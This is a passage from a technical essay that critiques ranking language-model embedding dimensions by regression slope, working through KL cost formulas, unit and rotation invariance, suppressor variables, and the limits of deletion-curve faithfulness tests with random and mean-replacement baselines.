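Cho and colleagues did not test removing dimensions in random order, so it is unclear how much of the 30 to 40% is due to the ranking. Models may tolerate the loss of many arbitrary dimensions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed at most a few dozen random last-layer dimensions, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.1%. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues studied a different setting, vectors that summarize whole texts. They removed up to half the coordinates at random and lost less than 10% of performance on retrieval and classification.

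The removal test also did not compare the saliency scores with any other ranking. A simpler ranking, such as one based on the length of each column or the average size of the matching hidden-state coordinate, might have done as well or better.

Xu ran both kinds of comparison on the output embeddings of ten models, but removed directions that combine dimensions rather than single dimensions. One ranking used singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction. Removing the weakest 20% of directions raised the loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token, by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random directions did. A second ranking used estimates of how much removing each direction would change the predicted distribution. Removal by this ranking raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal did. A plausible measure of importance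 can therefore do worse than chance, and detecting this requires a random baseline.

Xu also replaced the removed values with their average over other documents, whereas Cho and colleagues set them to zero. Zeroing a dimension removes both its constant contribution to the logits and the part that varies between contexts. According to the derivation, the regression slope estimates the constant part, so zeroing favors the regression score more than Xu's procedure would.

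Cho and colleagues did not measure KL or loss for individual contexts. Xu did, and found that damage can be very uneven. When Xu altered only the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least, the median document was harmed about as much as by a random change of equal size. The average loss was clearly higher than under the random change, because the worst-hit tenth of documents accounted for at least 63% of the total excess in every model.

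## What does a regression slope measure, and what does it leave out?

The removal tests don't show why ranking dimensions by slope should work, but we can directly calculate the effect of removing a dimension. This effect has a constant part and a part that varies between contexts, and the slope reflects only the constant part. The slope also depends on the units of each coordinate, which don't affect the model's predictions.

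### The cost of removing one dimension

The earlier formula for the probabilities after zeroing column i of E also gives the damage in one context, measured as the KL divergence from the original distribution p to the new one. Let m be the average of column i under the model's prediction, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. Then the damage is exactly

KL = h[i]·m + log Σ p(w)·exp(−E[w,i]·h[i])

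If removal changes the logits only slightly, the logarithm is close to −h[i]·m + ½·h[i]²·v, where v is the variance of column i under the same prediction. The terms containing m cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ ½·h[i]²·v

Removing the coordinate therefore changes the model's predictions more when the coordinate is far from zero in either direction, and when the column differs between tokens with high predicted probability.

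Over many contexts, the average of h[i]² equals the square of its mean plus its variance. If v doesn't rise or fall systematically with h[i]², then

average KL ≈ ½·(mean² + variance of h[i])·v

where v is now the column's average variance. According to the derivation that Cho and colleagues gave, the slope estimates the mean with its sign reversed. It contains no information about the variance of h[i] or about v.

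The table works this out for two invented dimensions, with costs in nats.

| | Dimension A | Dimension B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of h[i] | 2 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of h[i] | 0.2 | 2 |
| Variance of the column | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Saliency score (size of the slope) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Cost due to the mean | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |
| Cost due to variation | 0.0002 | 0.0800 |
| Total cost of removal | 0.0202 | 0.0802 |

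The slope ranks A twenty times above B, yet removing B costs four times as much. Nearly all of A's cost comes from its mean, so the slope describes A well. B pushes some tokens up in one context and down in the next, and these effects almost cancel in the average. (Fixing each coordinate at its mean, instead of at zero, would leave only the cost due to variation.)

Dimension 2 of the toy model is an extreme case of B, with a mean of exactly zero. The toy model also shows where the approximation is inaccurate. After "The kitten grew into a", the formula gives 0.21 nats for dimension 2, where the true value is 0.33, and 0.05 for dimension 1, where the true value is 0.25. Removing dimension 1 raises the logit of *yak* by 4 relative to the other two tokens, which is too large a change for the approximation, and *yak* has so little probability beforehand that it contributes little to v. The formula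 can therefore underestimate the effect of removing dimensions that keep rare tokens improbable. These dimensions tend to have a large mean, and the slope scores such dimensions highly. In a model with thousands of dimensions, most single contributions should be small enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

Ranking by slope would still work if all columns had similar variances and if coordinates with larger means also varied more. Whether real models meet these conditions has to be tested, and Cho and colleagues don't report how much each column or hidden-state coordinate varies.

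### Units and standardized slopes

If we multiply column i of E by a constant c and divide h[i] by c in every context, each product E[w,i]·h[i] stays the same, and so do all the model's predictions. This is easy to do in an untied model. The final normalization usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so we only have to divide that weight, and any learned bias, by c. In a tied model, the edit would also change the input embedding.

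The model behaves as before, but the slope shrinks by a factor of c. With c = 20, dimension A's mean falls from 2 to 0.1 and its score falls with it, so A and B tie. With c = 40, B ranks first. The effect of removing A is still 0.0202 nats, because the variance of its column has grown by a factor of c². An editor could put all the dimensions with nonzero slopes in any order by choosing a constant for each one. The raw slope can therefore measure importance only if the columns are on comparable scales.

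When predictors have different units, statisticians typically multiply each slope by its predictor's standard deviation. They usually also divide by the target's standard deviation, but that is the same for every dimension and doesn't affect the ranking. Rescaling a column doesn't change this standardized slope, because if the column's standard deviation grows by some factor, the slope shrinks by the same factor. The standardized slope also fits the cost formula better. If we use the column's standard deviation under the model's predictions, half the square of the standardized slope is exactly the cost due to the mean. This cost is ½·(2·0.1)² = 0.02 for A and ½·(0.1·0.2)² = 0.0002 for B. But A's standardized slope is still ten times B's, because standardizing adds no information about variation.

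The same freedom to rescale dimensions also causes problems for cosine similarity. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommender systems that learn one vector per user and one per item. Rescaling the dimensions can change the similarities between items while leaving every prediction the same. In one special case, such a rescaling makes the similarity between any two different items zero.

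Steck and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. The scale of each dimension is arbitrary when training penalizes only the size of the product of the two matrices, but fixed when it penalizes each matrix separately. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply to their paper, also attributes the problem to the objective rather than the similarity measure.

The penalty on each matrix resembles weight decay, a common way of discouraging large weights in neural networks. So the units in a trained language model are probably not arbitrary. However, Steck and colleagues warn that deep models often combine several kinds of regularization in different layers, and their combined effect on the scale of each dimension is hard to see. A column could have a small slope partly because of how the developers set the penalties. Standardizing would remove this uncertainty with almost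 no extra work.

### Rotated axes

Rescaling is one of many changes that don't affect the predictions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes a broader set, in which any invertible linear map, including one that mixes coordinates, is applied to the hidden state and the next layer applies its inverse. Cain applied such maps to a small network trained on images of digits. Every prediction stayed the same and no logit changed by more than about 0.00002, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average.

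This also means nobody can identify a model's axes from its outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the output probabilities determine the final hidden state only up to a linear transformation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a related theorem that if two models give the same probabilities and their representations are varied enough, their last-layer vectors differ only by a linear map.

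Rotating the axes changes the scores. In the toy model's original axes, the slopes have sizes 2.2 and 0. After the 45-degree rotation that produced a "cat dimension" and a "dog dimension", both slopes have size 1.6.

Unlike rescaling, rotation also changes what deletion does, because zeroing the dog dimension removes something different from zeroing either original dimension. Zeroing either rotated dimension raises the loss by 0.50 nats, and the two have equal scores, so the scores rank them correctly. In the original axes, zeroing one dimension raises the loss by 0.25 nats and zeroing the other raises it by 0.33, but the dimension with the larger effect has a score of zero. The same method can therefore be faithful in one set of axes and unfaithful in another, even though the model computes the same function.

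Rotation is therefore an objection mainly to the idea that individual dimensions have their own importance, and less to the regression. Someone who wants to delete columns from a particular matrix can reasonably ask which ones matter, but the answer depends on that matrix's axes as well as on what the model has learned.

One way to standardize the axes is whitening, which Cain discusses as a choice of coordinates. It transforms the hidden states so that every coordinate has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two different coordinates averages zero. In those axes, the average damage from removing a dimension is about half its column's variance, whatever the dimension's mean. The slope would then indicate only how much of that damage is constant across contexts, not the total.

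### Rare tokens count as much as common ones

The regression gives a comma the same weight as a token that appears once in a million words, whereas the cost formula weights tokens by probability. If token frequency were exactly proportional to one divided by rank, the 1,000 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 would receive 66% of the weight in the cost formula but only 2% in the regression.

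If the log-linear relation held exactly, every token would lie on the same plane and any weighting would recover the same slopes. The weighting matters because of the Jensen gap, which can be large for the rare tokens that make up most of the cases. If the gaps for these tokens vary along some direction in the embedding, the regression will adjust its slopes to fit them, even if that makes it less accurate for the tokens the model usually predicts. A simple check would be to repeat the regression with each token weighted by its averaged probability. If the slopes barely changed, rare tokens would not be distorting them.

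Weighting also affects standardization. A column that holds 1 for half of the rare tokens, −1 for the other half and 0 for all common tokens has a standard deviation close to 1 across the vocabulary. Under a typical prediction, its standard deviation is close to zero because the likely tokens all have the value 0. A slope standardized by the spread across the vocabulary would therefore exaggerate this dimension's importance. Using the spread under the model's predictions would correct this, but it requires going through the contexts one by one, and the coordinate's mean square is then easy to calculate too.

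### Correlated columns

If other columns nearly duplicate column i, the data contain little information about what happens when column i alone changes, so the estimate of its slope becomes less certain. The usual measure of this effect is the variance inflation factor, 1 ÷ (1 − R²ᵢ), where R²ᵢ is the share of column i's variation that the other columns can predict.

Uncertainty of this kind is unlikely to be a serious problem here, because the regression has so many cases. Suppose the other columns predict 90% of some column in GPT-2, which gives an inflation factor of 10. With about 50,000 tokens and an R² of 0.89, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 for the fully standardized slope. If GPT-2's 768 columns were uncorrelated and contributed equally, each standardized slope would be about 0.034, or seven times as large. (The usual formula treats the errors as independent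 noise, which the Jensen gap isn't, so this is only a rough guide.)

Correlation also affects what a slope means, and the inflation factor doesn't reveal this. Suppose two predictors have correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with the target and of 0.3 with each other. The standardized slope of the weaker one is

(0.1 − 0.3·0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = −0.15

The slope is negative although the predictor rises with the target, and the variance inflation factor is only 1.10. The sign flips whenever the correlation between the predictors exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the target, here 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports such a reversal in an analysis with the same inflation factor. Cho and colleagues did not report how often a dimension's slope and its rank correlation have opposite signs.

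Statisticians have proposed many other ways to divide credit among correlated predictors. One is the drop in R² when we leave out a predictor and refit the regression, which is 0.022 for the weaker predictor in this example. Another is the Shapley value, which averages the gain in R² from adding the predictor over every order in which the predictors can be added, and gives 0.016. A third is the predictor's squared correlation with the target, which ignores the other predictor and gives 0.010. All three values are small, but none of these measures is simply the size of the slope.

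*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls importance inherently subjective and argues that whether correlation should lower a variable's importance depends on what the measure is for. *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) distinguishes coefficients in a linear model, which can describe an association even if the model is only an approximation, from importance measures, which are meant to quantify how much a variable helps with prediction.

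Measures based on refitting have a drawback when the goal is to delete dimensions from a language model. If a column is dropped and the regression is refitted, the coefficients on correlated columns adjust to compensate for part of the loss, so a redundant column appears unimportant. But zeroing a column of E doesn't change the other coordinates of the hidden state, so nothing compensates. A slope is closer to this kind of deletion because it describes a change in one column with the rest held fixed.

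Still, rescaling a column doesn't affect the drop in R², which is an advantage over the raw slope. The drop also ranks dimensions in the same order as the t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error. The p-values from the steering experiments come from the same statistic, so Cho and colleagues could have used them to rank the dimensions independently of units.

Correlation matters even more when several dimensions are removed at once. The effect of removing two is approximately the sum of their separate effects plus h[i]·h[j] times the covariance of their columns under the prediction. Suppose two coordinates both equal 2 and their columns each have a variance of 0.01. Removing either one alone changes the prediction by 0.02 nats. If the covariance is −0.009, the columns largely cancel each other, and removing both changes the prediction by only 0.004 nats. If the covariance is 0.009,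 removing both changes it by 0.076 nats. Individual scores can't show this interaction, however accurate they are, and Cho and colleagues removed hundreds of dimensions together.

### Weights on features that carry no information

A broader objection comes from brain imaging, where researchers often train linear models to predict what a person is doing from recordings at many sites. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the weights of such models don't show where the relevant brain activity is. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best way to recover the signal is to compute x₁ − x₂, which gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. These weights are equal in size, although x₂ contains nothing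 about the signal. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor because it helps by canceling noise in another variable.

The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the model should predict, and the other 0.04. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the nearly uncorrelated channel twice the weight of the other. The authors warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

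To fix this, they replace each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output, which gives x₂ a score of zero in the heartbeat example. The weights themselves are safe to read this way only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

Later work extended the criticism to most popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels were related to the correct answer. Covariance-based scores identified those pixels almost perfectly when the signal was strong. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy, scored only around 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

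Removal tests don't solve the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated that setting a suppressor's weight to zero raises the prediction error whenever the suppressor shares noise with the informative feature, so a method that gives the suppressor a high score passes the test. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that faithfulness metrics have the same limitations as the methods they are meant to check. They propose that, as a minimum requirement for many uses of such explanations, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

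This objection also applies to embedding dimensions. Suppose four tokens differ in whether they are common (f = 1) or rare (f = −1), and whether they are nouns (n = 1) or not (n = −1). Column 1 of the output embedding holds f + n, column 2 holds n, and the hidden state is (1, −1) in every context. Each logit is then (f + n) − n = f, so a token's probability depends only on whether it is common.

| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 | Probability | With column 2 removed |
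|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | 2 | 1 | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Common non-noun | 0 | −1 | 44.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare noun | 0 | 1 | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare non-noun | −2 | −1 | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Column 2 has zero correlation with log probability, but its slope is as large as column 1's. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains such cases through conditioning: a suppressor like column 2 can become associated with the target once we hold another variable fixed. For instance, of the two tokens with a 0 in column 1, the one with the higher value in column 2 is rarer.

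So the slope does not show that column 2 encodes how common a token is. The model does need the column, though, because removing it raises the loss by 0.43 nats and makes the common noun seven times as probable as the common non-noun. A covariance score would rank the column last, making it the first candidate for deletion, so the slope is the better measure here of which dimensions the model needs.

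The disagreement is largely about what to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes faithfulness as whether a score reflects what the model does, and by that standard a suppressor's weight is justified. Haufe and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that most such methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that developers may want this information for pruning. They argue that knowing that a model uses a feature doesn't explain why. In the example, being a noun has no effect on a token's probability because both columns change together and their effects cancel, but the coordinate that stores this property still matters to the calculation.

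The regression also has the right target for this purpose, which is the model's own averaged probabilities. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) fit their explanations to a model's output because fitting them to the correct answers would explain the task instead of the model. By the same reasoning, the averaged probabilities are a better target than word counts from a corpus.

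This defense of the slope works only if the fitted slopes match weights that the model applies. In the four-token example they match exactly, because the hidden state never changes. In a real model, the Jensen gap can give a dimension a slope even if its hidden-state coordinate averages zero. Such a slope describes a pattern in the averaged probabilities rather than a step in the model's calculation, so Haufe and colleagues' objection would fully apply to it. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be common in large models.

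## What can removal in two orders prove?

Cho and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on the gap between the damage curves for ascending and descending removal. Researchers have used this kind of test for about a decade, and others have criticized it for almost as long. A gap is evidence that a ranking isn't arbitrary, but much of what people infer from it depends on choices unrelated to the ranking.

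### The area between the curves

Suppose a model's output is the sum of four parts worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting them one at a time from largest to smallest gives total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. Deleting them from smallest to largest gives total drops of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. The difference of 0.25 is the area between the two curves. No other ranking of these parts gives a larger area, a random ranking gives zero on average, and a reversed ranking gives −0.25.

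The numbers come from *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024), which compares this model with one whose parts are worth 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The second model's averages are 0.90 and 0.35, so its gap is 0.55. Both rankings are perfect, but the second gap is more than twice as large because one part accounts for most of the total. The area therefore depends on how concentrated importance is, as well as how well the scores capture it. In real text classifiers, Edin and colleagues found that the best achievable descending score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. They recommend placing each score on a scale between the worst and best possible orderings. Without such a scale, a wider gap in GPT-J than in Pythia would not mean that the regression scores are more faithful in GPT-J.

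### Where the test comes from

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), researchers erased words, hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors to see how a model's decisions changed. They also looked for deletions that improved decisions, to find parts that misled the model. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives their formula for a dimension's importance: the relative change in the correct answer's log-likelihood when the dimension is set to zero, averaged over a corpus. The formula uses deletion to compute the score, not to check another score.

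Image researchers used deletion to check heatmaps, which mark the pixels that supposedly explain a classification. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposes destroying image regions in both orders and measuring the area between the curves. It warns that this area depends on the classifier and the method of destroying regions as well as the heatmap. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats many later tests as variations of "pixel flipping" and argues that they share its flaws, including the assumption that features act separately.

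An insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores features, beginning with the most important. If the blank value is the same, restoring the top 30% of features gives the same input as deleting the bottom 70%. The ascending curve that Cho and colleagues plotted is therefore an insertion curve read from right to left. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, omits ascending deletion because of this equivalence.

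Language researchers mostly use two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted answer's probability when the supposedly important words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. Edin and colleagues explain that, for a whole ranking, comprehensiveness is the average drop as words are removed in descending order of importance, and sufficiency is the average drop as they are removed in ascending order.

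In all these tests, performance can drop because the altered input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. A classifier may fail on a half-blank image simply because it saw nothing like it in training. A test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by retraining the model after each deletion. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. They instead fine-tune a model once on randomly masked text, so that inputs with deletions resemble its training data.

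The problem is smaller at the output layer of an untied model, because no later layer receives an unusual input. It returns when the model generates text, because the altered output becomes part of the model's input. It also arises in GPT-2, where the deletion changes the input embedding too. Retraining wouldn't help much, because it would show whether a model can learn to do without certain dimensions, not whether this model uses them.

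### Conflicting verdicts

Recent reviews have found that the tests often disagree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that insertion, deletion, ROAR and a related test rank the same image-explanation methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method that beat the leading ones on existing metrics. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. They did this by exploiting the difference between normal inputs and inputs with missing words.

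Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can each favor opposite explanations of the same output. They don't conclude that one of the measures must be wrong, because in their view "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons to make, what counts as a favorable result, or how to combine the results. Anyone running a test has to justify these choices for the purpose at hand.

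Shanklin and colleagues discuss explanations of single predictions, but ranking dimensions involves the same choices. Cho and colleagues zeroed columns and compared averaged probabilities, and both choices favor a score based on averages.

Researchers still use the two-order gap. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports it as a measure of faithfulness for image models, but averages the results over three replacement values: black, the mean color and a blurred image.

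### The middle of the ranking

The gap gives very little weight to the middle of a ranking. If n dimensions have separate costs that simply add up, and c(r) is the cost of the dimension ranked r from the top, then

area between the curves = Σ (n + 1 − 2r)·c(r) ÷ n

For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the top-ranked dimension has a weight of almost 1, the bottom-ranked one almost −1, and the two in the middle about 0.001 and −0.001. Suppose the true effect of removing a dimension falls evenly from the top rank to the bottom. Randomly reordering the middle 384 dimensions would then shrink the expected area by only an eighth, and reversing them would shrink it by only a quarter.

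So a score can produce a large gap even if it identifies only a few vital dimensions and a few useless ones and orders the rest at random. This matters for pruning because a cutoff at 30 or 40% falls among the remaining dimensions, whose order has little effect on the area.

Removing one band of the ranking at a time would be more informative. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) split the neurons of three image networks into ten bands by weight, removed each band separately and retrained. Removing the top band reduced accuracy to about chance on one dataset for two of the networks, and retraining didn't restore it. The networks recovered from the loss of any other band. A two-order plot could have suggested that importance declined smoothly with weight across all the neurons, when only the top tenth stood out.

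### Random removal as a baseline

A flat ascending curve is good evidence for a ranking only if removing the same number of dimensions at random does more damage. Madsen and colleagues also compare against a random baseline, counting an explanation as faithful only if masking its highest-ranked words does more damage than masking random words.

A random curve is unnecessary when the harm from each removal simply adds up, because its expected area is then exactly halfway between the other two (0.625 in the four-part example). In neural networks the harm often doesn't add up, and both orders can then be worse than random. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of small image classifiers by how strongly each one singles out a class. In the second layer of one network, removing the highest-ranked neurons did the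 most harm, but removing the lowest-ranked ones also did more harm than removing neurons at random, so the ranking would have looked successful without the random curve.

The best evidence on random removal from embeddings comes from an experiment by Takeshita and colleagues, which tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets, with ten random draws of the coordinates to remove. When half the coordinates were removed, losses stayed below 10% except for an encoder called Contriever, which lost 12.7% on retrieval. The ten draws gave similar results, so it hardly mattered which half was removed.

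Takeshita and colleagues first tested three familiar explanations: vectors crowded into a narrow cone, correlated coordinates, and a few extreme coordinates that contribute most of the performance. None accounted for the result. They then removed one coordinate at a time and found that many removals improved performance. On the classification benchmark, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates of the encoder E5-large were "degrading" in this sense. Their explanation is that removing a random half takes out both helpful and harmful coordinates, whose effects largely cancel.

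This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing a single coordinate changed E5-large's score of about 0.714 by only a few ten-thousandths, so whether many coordinates count as "degrading" may depend on the choice of test data. The effects of single removals also can't fully explain what happens when 512 coordinates are removed together, and Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study combinations. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) favor redundancy as the explanation. They kept only the first quarter of the coordinates with very little loss in performance, and choosing coordinates at random gave much the same results. Performance held up best on classification and clustering, where the vectors also varied along fewer independent directions.

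Random removal affects a language model's output layer more than it affects vector search. A search engine that compares vectors uses only the order of the similarities, and halving them all preserves that order. Removing a random half of the output dimensions also halves each logit on average, but softmax depends on the size of the differences between logits. In the toy model, halving the logits 3, 1 and −2 lowers the probability of *cat* from 87.6% to 69.0%. *Cat* is still the most likely word, but text sampled from the model becomes more random.

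Takeshita and colleagues also ran almost exactly this experiment on two language models, removing the first or last half of the final hidden state and the matching half of the output embedding. The order of the coordinates is arbitrary, so either half is close to a random choice. The table shows three of their six tasks: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) and math word problems (GSM8K).

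| Model and task | Full model | First half removed | Last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.1 | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD v2 | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SQuAD v2 | 50.12 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 76.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Takeshita and colleagues count three of the six tasks as robust because both models kept over 80% of their original scores on them. The SQuAD result is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 50.07% of the questions in that benchmark's development set have no answer in the passage, so a model that never answered would get the same score. The MMLU result is real, and Qwen's score barely fell, but MMLU only requires the model to choose one of four options. Both models' scores collapsed on GSM8K, which requires a long chain of working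 where one wrong token can spoil the answer.

Whether these results support or weaken Cho and colleagues' claim depends on how demanding their measure is. Scores on an undemanding measure can barely change when an arbitrary half of the output dimensions is removed, so a flat ascending curve is weak evidence for the ranking. If the measure is demanding, arbitrary removal lowers scores drastically, and a ranking that avoided that drop would be impressive. It isn't obvious where MAUVE on freely generated text falls between these extremes. Random removal might have reached the 0.80 limit at 5% of the dimensions or at 35%, and only the second figure would undermine the claim.

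Related work often uses random removal as a control, which shows how much of the damage from a targeted deletion is due to the targeting. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose removal hurt Llama 3.1 8B's math performance about seven times as much as removing five random heads. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored zero on all four benchmarks only after nearly 10% of its neurons were removed at random.

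### Removing many dimensions together

A flat ascending curve also doesn't prove that the deleted dimensions mattered less than the ones that remain. Edin and colleagues describe a model that outputs 0.7 if either x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if either x₃ or x₄ is present. Deleting x₁ and x₃ doesn't change the output, but neither is less important than the other input in its pair. Deleting x₂ and x₄ instead wouldn't change the output either. The curve shows only that one input from each pair is enough to keep the output the same.

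Trained networks contain redundancy on this scale. In one layer of an image classifier, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 top-ranked neurons to destroy the classifier's performance, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. They also point out the reverse problem, in which two neurons carry no information about the answer separately but determine it together, so a score for individual neurons would rank both last.

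Sometimes no ranking can be right at every cutoff. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that one ordering gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one. Output dimensions can violate this condition. In the earlier example of two columns that largely cancel, removing either one alone raises the loss by 0.02 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.004. If removing a third, unrelated dimension raises the loss by 0.01 nats, that dimension is the best single one to delete, but the best two to delete are the canceling pair, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

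### What replaces a deleted value

A transformer has no "off" value for a coordinate, so deleting one means replacing its value with another number. Zero is the simplest choice. Mean replacement uses the coordinate's average over many texts, and resampling uses its value from another text chosen at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing makes it neutral for the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled option because every value it uses occurs naturally.

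In the earlier formula for the output layer, zeroing a dimension gives both the mean term and the variance term. Replacing it with its mean leaves only the variance term, and resampling doubles that term because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. The table gives the results in nats for the earlier dimensions A and B and a new dimension C, which has a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a column variance of 0.01.

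| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost with zero | 0.0202 | 0.0802 | 0.0013 |
| Cost with the mean | 0.0002 | 0.0800 | 0.00125 |
| Cost with resampling | 0.0004 | 0.1600 | 0.0025 |

The score ranks A above C. Zeroing confirms this, since A costs about 16 times as much. Mean replacement reverses it, with C costing about six times as much as A. A score based on the mean can therefore pass one test and fail the other on the same model. (B costs more than A under every replacement, so the score is wrong about that pair in any case.)

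Experiments on other parts of networks give no general rule about whether zeroing or mean replacement is harsher. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing much less damaging than mean replacement in image networks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing too aggressive in a transformer, where it can push later layers into unfamiliar states. The choice hardly mattered in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same pattern of effects with zeros, means and values from contrasting inputs.

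The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when most of the model is replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when researchers removed selected components. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The far end of an ascending curve also keeps only the highest-scoring dimensions, so its shape may depend heavily on the use of zeros.

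Mean replacement is the more relevant test for pruning. Someone who deletes 300 columns can multiply each by its coordinate's mean, add up the results and store the sum as one fixed number per token. This single extra column restores the constant part of every deleted dimension, so only the part that varies between contexts is lost.

### Testing a score against its own target

Cho and colleagues' KL test uses averaged probabilities, the same quantity the regression predicts, and the cost formula shows how close this comes to circularity. If a dimension's effects are small and its coordinate varies independently of the rest of the prediction, the ups and downs nearly cancel in the average, leaving

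KL between averages ≈ ½·mean²·v

with v the column's variance, as before. This is the "cost due to the mean" from the previous section. By this measure, deleting A looks far worse than deleting B, although B does more damage in actual contexts.

Using different text for the two steps, such as fitting the slopes on Wikipedia and measuring KL on books, guards against slopes that fit only one corpus, but both steps still miss any effect that cancels between contexts.

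Passing the test is still evidence that the slopes identify columns that shape the model's average output. The test could have failed if the columns had very different spreads, or if the slopes had come from the Jensen gap and had little to do with the effect of deletion. But passing can't show that the other columns are unimportant.

Møller and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They train a network to produce image explanations that score well on insertion and deletion curves, so high scores on those curves are expected. They therefore also report other tests, including one of whether the explanations change when the model's parameters are randomized.

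Cho and colleagues use MAUVE for that purpose, but it only partly resolves the circularity. The collapse in descending order adds little evidence, because removing a dimension that keeps rare tokens improbable fills the text with rare tokens, which MAUVE would detect even if the model still used context perfectly well. The ascending result is more informative, since it suggests that the model can still fit words to their context well enough to produce coherent text with the remaining dimensions.

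MAUVE compares two collections of texts as wholes. Shuffling the texts within either collection leaves the score unchanged, so the score might not reveal that a pruned model writes fluently but responds less to each prompt. A direct check, which would need no new model runs, is to measure KL at every position of the book samples and then average the results. This would count damage that now cancels because the probabilities are averaged first.

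## Which dimensions get high scores, and why?

If a slope estimates the mean hidden state, outlier dimensions should get the highest scores because they take extreme values for most inputs. This prediction still needs testing, since measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that in large models the slopes may come mostly from the Jensen gap. But other researchers have removed outlier dimensions and measured the damage to the model, which shows whether those dimensions would deserve high scores.

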